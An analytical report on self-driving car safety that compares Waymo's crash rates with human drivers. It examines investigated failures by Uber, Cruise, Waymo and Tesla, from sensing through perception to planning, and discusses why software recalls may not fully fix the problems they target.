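At the human rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its category of serious and fatal crashes contains only about three. By this calculation, the record is long enough to show a lower fatal crash rate if at most one of the three was fatal, but slightly too short if two were.

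The benchmark also favors Waymo because it covers whole urban areas, including fast roads where crashes are more likely to kill. If the human rate on streets like those Waymo drives on is only half the benchmark, every figure in the table doubles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone.

A smaller improvement would take even longer to prove. If a fleet's true fatal crash rate were half the human rate, the fleet would need to drive more than 800 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace its total would pass 800 million in early 2029.

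Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in the place of each driver in turn. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the system would reduce deaths, but the simulations don't measure how often the real cars will cause fatal crashes of their own.

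### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese fleets

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The IIHS researchers judged 10 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to be police-reportable. Some of these happened with a human supervisor on board. Zoox's cars crashed about two and a half times as often as human drivers if they drove one million miles in that time, but 75% less often if they drove ten million.

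Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that the IIHS study and Jang's comparison cover. Its crashes would appear in later federal data, but calculating a valid crash rate would also require its mileage, separated into trips with and without a human supervisor. Mileage from customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is no substitute, because those drivers can prevent crashes that the system would have caused.

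The Standing General Order applies only to US roads, so it provides no data on robotaxi fleets in Chinese cities, such as Baidu's Apollo Go. No known independent study uses the methods described here to compare those fleets with local human drivers.

Waymo's results can't fill these gaps, because crash rates differ between companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, whose driving is more like a robotaxi's than the average motorist's is. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though both operated in the same city. Each company's cars had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver, and the counts included minor contacts, so this is weak evidence about serious crashes. The difference is still a good reason not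 to judge one company's safety by another's record.

### Crash rates and perception

None of these studies isolates the effect of perception on crash rates. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or tired, and the company designs them to obey speed limits. They also use maps, choose their own routes and can get help from remote staff in unusual situations. Each of these could reduce crashes even if the cars detected pedestrians no better than people do.

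The drop in single-vehicle crashes may not be due only to better perception. A car must detect the lane and any obstacles to stay on the road, but many human drivers leave the road because they are speeding, drunk or asleep, and a computer with mediocre perception could avoid many of those crashes. At intersections, the car has to detect the traffic light and the crossing vehicles, but it can also prevent crashes by waiting for larger gaps or choosing a route with fewer difficult left turns.

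Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists depend more directly on perception. The 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries would be hard to achieve if Waymo's system often detected people in its path too late. Slowing down beside parked cars would also reduce these injuries, so the figure does not measure detection alone.

Front-to-rear crashes can provide evidence about both kinds of detection error. A car that fails to detect stopped traffic will hit the vehicle in front, and Waymo's cars rarely do. A car that brakes for objects that aren't there should be hit from behind more often, and the IIHS data show no sign of that. But a longer following distance would also reduce both kinds of crash, since it gives the car more time to detect a hazard and lets it brake more gently.

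Waymo could help show whether better perception reduces crashes by publishing crashes and miles separately for each generation of its sensors. If pedestrian crashes per mile fell in the same city after a sensor upgrade, while the rate of crashes that depend less on perception stayed the same, better perception would be a likely cause. The software usually changes too, so the comparison would also need a record of other changes.

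## What investigations and recalls attribute to perception

Because investigations and recalls draw on the car's logs, they can sometimes show why a particular car hit someone or broke a traffic law, which crash rates can't. In several of the best-known cases, the software had detected the person or object in front of the car, and the decisive failure came later.

### Five questions for each failure

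Five questions, asked in order, help to locate a failure:

1. Did a sensor record the person, object or signal?
2. Did the software detect that something was there?
3. Did it classify the thing correctly?
4. Did it track the thing's position and movement correctly?
5. Did the car respond properly and in time?

The first four questions concern perception, and the fifth covers prediction, planning and control. The table applies the questions to the cases in this section, with "not established" where the public record has no answer.

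| Case | Sensed | Detected | Classified | Tracked | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Too late |
| Cruise, pedestrian under the car, 2023 | Yes | Briefly | No | No | No |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Not established | No |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No |
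| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not established | Not established | Braked, but hit the child |
| Waymo, school buses, before the fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not established | No |
| Waymo, school buses, after the fix | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not always | Not established | No |
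| Waymo, police officer's signals, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently lost | No |
| Tesla, red lights | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No |

Federal investigators examined Uber's data themselves, but most of the evidence on Waymo comes from recall reports, which the company writes and files with NHTSA. Waymo's engineers know the system best, but the company has an interest in describing each defect narrowly.

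### Uber, 2018

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself at about 70 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software interpreted the woman, who was walking her bicycle across the road from the left.

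| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object (from lidar) | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
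| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labeled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions showed her moving steadily toward the car's lane, but without them the software treated her as standing still after each change.

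A car at that speed needs about 38 meters to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking. The car was still about 51 meters away when the software first labeled her a bicycle, so a correct prediction of her path at that moment could have prevented the crash, even with the wrong label.

Perception was only part of the failure. Once the software recognized the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to limit false alarms. The car covered almost 20 meters in that second. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent the collision, so it only sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

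Uber disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber told the NTSB that it had since removed the one-second delay, started keeping an object's tracking history when its label changed, and stopped disabling the Volvo's emergency braking.

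### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 6 meters at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and published Exponent's analysis in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after that kind of collision instead of staying where it was. A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

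A detector could score well on the benchmarks described earlier and still fail in the same way, because they do not test whether it can recognize a person lying under the car. The car also lacked a simple safeguard that would have kept it still after any contact with a pedestrian until a person had checked.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay stopped after such a crash. The fix was never really tested in a large driverless fleet. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

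### Poles, gates and chains

In May 2024, a driverless Waymo that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a utility pole at 13 km/h. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles the next month. The car had detected the pole but treated it as something it could safely touch. According to Waymo's recall report, perception had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley.

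A damage score is useful because a car that avoided all contact would stop for twigs and blowing leaves. But it also means that a car can detect an object correctly and still hit it because the software misclassified it.

An earlier Waymo recall followed a December 2023 incident in which two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software detected the pickup but wrongly predicted its movement because of the way it was facing.

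Waymo's cars also hit gates and chains across driveways and roads. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, and Waymo reported the other nine later. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, so the public can't tell how many were perception failures.

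Chains are hard to detect. At a distance of 20 meters, the scan lines of the short-range lidars on the TruckDrive truck are about 12 centimeters apart, so a chain 3 centimeters thick can hang between two of them. An occupancy grid with 40-centimeter cells could also miss it. A closed gate is much larger, so a pure sensing failure is less likely.

Waymo finished installing the improved software on December 26, 2024, but did not decide to issue a recall until May 2025. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but does not claim that it eliminated them. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025.

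### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with no one at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

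By Waymo's account, perception worked well in this collision. The company stated that its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If the car braked at 7 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner.

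However, the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. At the same braking rate, Waymo's car needed only about half a meter more to stop, so it would probably have avoided the child at 15 mph. A careful driver might well have slowed to that speed beside double-parked cars outside a school.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time, whether it obeyed the speed limit, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB has also opened an investigation. Neither agency was publicly known to have reached a conclusion by early December 2026.

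### Passing stopped school buses

In some failures, the car breaks a traffic rule but doesn't hit anything. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo reached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

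In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to an update that changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

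By this account, the cars had recognized the bus and begun to respond correctly. The error was in prediction and in how the planner prioritized two conflicting rules, so a better detector would not have helped.

Waymo installed a correction between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions. It said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

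The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses and said that five happened after Waymo had assured it of a fix, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked whether the company had agreed to do so (Topka, 2025). The five later passes are only weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

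The federal evidence is stronger. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and examines whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA lists the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The NTSB has been investigating separately since January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

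The fix could have reduced the incident rate even with most incidents occurring after it, because the later period is longer and the fleet has grown. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between the faulty update and the end of the repair. They drove more than 100 million between then and the end of June 2026. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, for example, the rate per mile would have fallen by about three quarters. But Waymo claimed that it had corrected the defect, and repeated violations are hard to reconcile with that.

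Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. Citations undercount violations, since someone has to record the car and issue a ticket. Waymo's first known case led to no citation, and schools also close for the summer.

The cause of the later incidents is not established. The cars may still be giving the wrong rule priority or failing to detect a stop arm. A remote worker could also have misjudged the scene. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and when remote staff may let a car proceed.

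### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company's first recall for this problem covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
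| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16–29 | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more, on the same day |
| November 11 | California's freeway ban takes effect |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the closure signs, which is a perception failure. It is not clear whether they failed to detect the signs or detected them but did not treat them as applying. For the Bay Area incidents, Waymo writes that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone, so the failure could have been in perception, planning, or both.

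The June update was supposed to help with both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected a possible zone. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff.

The November incidents ended Waymo's freeway service. Three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo moved onto the shoulder, apparently to get past a rolling roadblock that the Highway Patrol was using to slow traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department will keep its freeway ban in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

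Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

The first recall, for closed freeway lanes, had no permanent remedy by the end of November, so Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents since October. It also repeated that its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

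The second recall concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The car had apparently recognized the gesture but did not keep applying it while the officer was hidden. An ordinary tracker can estimate where a hidden person is, but the car must also retain that person's instructions. Waymo completed an update for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

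A May 2026 recall is a clearer example of cars detecting a hazard but responding badly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane they could not safely cross, but slow down instead of stopping.

### Teslas and red lights

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and is separate from the agency's inquiry into FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

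The agency had 18 complaints and one media report of Teslas that failed to stop properly at a red light, stay stopped, or detect and display the light's color correctly. Tesla had to report six more cases under the Standing General Order in which the car drove through a red light and crashed. Four of those crashes injured people. Other reports describe Teslas that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

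The car's display can help identify which part of the system failed. If the screen shows green when the light is red, perception has probably failed. If it shows red and the car drives on anyway, the fault is more likely in planning, or in deciding which light applies to the car's lane. Drivers' complaints rarely contain enough detail to distinguish these failures.

At least some of the cars that crashed had first come to a complete stop, so they had responded to something at the intersection, perhaps the red light. They may then have followed a light meant for another lane. This is plausible because the networks tested by Zou and colleagues matched lights to movements poorly, but NHTSA has not confirmed it.

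Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or signals repeatedly caused the software to make errors. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted on the problem there, but that does not show whether Tesla corrected the general weakness or only the software's behavior at that intersection.

Tesla says that FSD is a driver assistance system and that the driver must pay full attention at all times. NHTSA is therefore also asking whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. A driver waiting at a red light has little time to react if the car suddenly pulls into cross traffic. No NHTSA finding on the cause was publicly known by early December 2026.

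### How these failures fit with low injury rates

Waymo's cars can repeatedly break traffic rules around school buses and still injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Breaking a traffic rule usually causes no harm, because a crash also requires someone to be in the way. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, it cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

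Waymo also argues in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. This is true of a child already in view, but much less so of one who steps out from in front of the bus. With firm braking and a half-second delay, a car traveling at 30 km/h needs about 9 meters to stop. If a child appears 5 meters ahead, the car hits the child at about 27 km/h. The law requires drivers to stop because they may detect a child too late to avoid a collision.

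Rare violations hardly affect an average injury crash rate. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars would have driven about 22 million miles during the 40 days that contained the 11 closed-lane incidents. At the company's injury crash rate for surface streets, they would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance. If one of the 11 incidents had injured someone, the total would have risen by about 7%, which is well within random variation. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, so an injury there would not have appeared in it.

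The absence of injuries in 11 incidents is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if each had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none:

0.76¹¹ = 0.05

The real uncertainty is larger because the three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure. A collision in a freeway work zone could also kill several workers at once.

Shared software makes such groups of incidents more likely. A layout of cones that confuses one Waymo can confuse every Waymo that arrives, as may have happened with the seven cars on May 18. Human drivers may still correctly read a row of cones that the driver ahead misunderstood. Shared software also lets Waymo correct the whole fleet within days.

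### Why a software fix may not hold

A fix can remove one cause of a violation and leave others in place. Waymo's school bus update stopped its cars from giving too much weight to clearing the way. It may have done little for cases where another vehicle hides the stop arm or the car approaches the bus from an unusual angle. Better information about planned closures does not cover a roadblock that the police have just set up.

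Later updates can also introduce new faults. The school bus defect began with a change to prediction that Waymo presumably made to improve its driving in other situations. In a large network that handles many tasks, retraining for one situation can change the output in others, so engineers have to repeat old tests with every release. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks whether Waymo's failed repairs are a side effect of its move toward end-to-end learning, and questions how the company validates quick fixes. Waymo has not published a technical account of why the repairs fell short, so the first question can't be answered from public information.

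Fixes for rare failures take a long time to validate on the road. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes on three days in about five and a half weeks, or roughly once every two weeks. At that rate, the chance of going six weeks without an incident would be e⁻³, or 5%. Waymo would therefore need about six incident-free weeks of normal freeway driving to show with 95% confidence that its update had helped at all. It resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the update, so it must have relied mainly on simulation, recordings and other tests, which can cover only the closures that engineers thought to include.

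Some fixes also reduce missed detections but increase false ones, as in emergency braking. A car that treats every cone as a lane closure will brake for one that has fallen off a truck, and a sudden stop on a freeway is dangerous.

The best test of a repair is to compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after each update. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its cars has had, but neither has published the answer.
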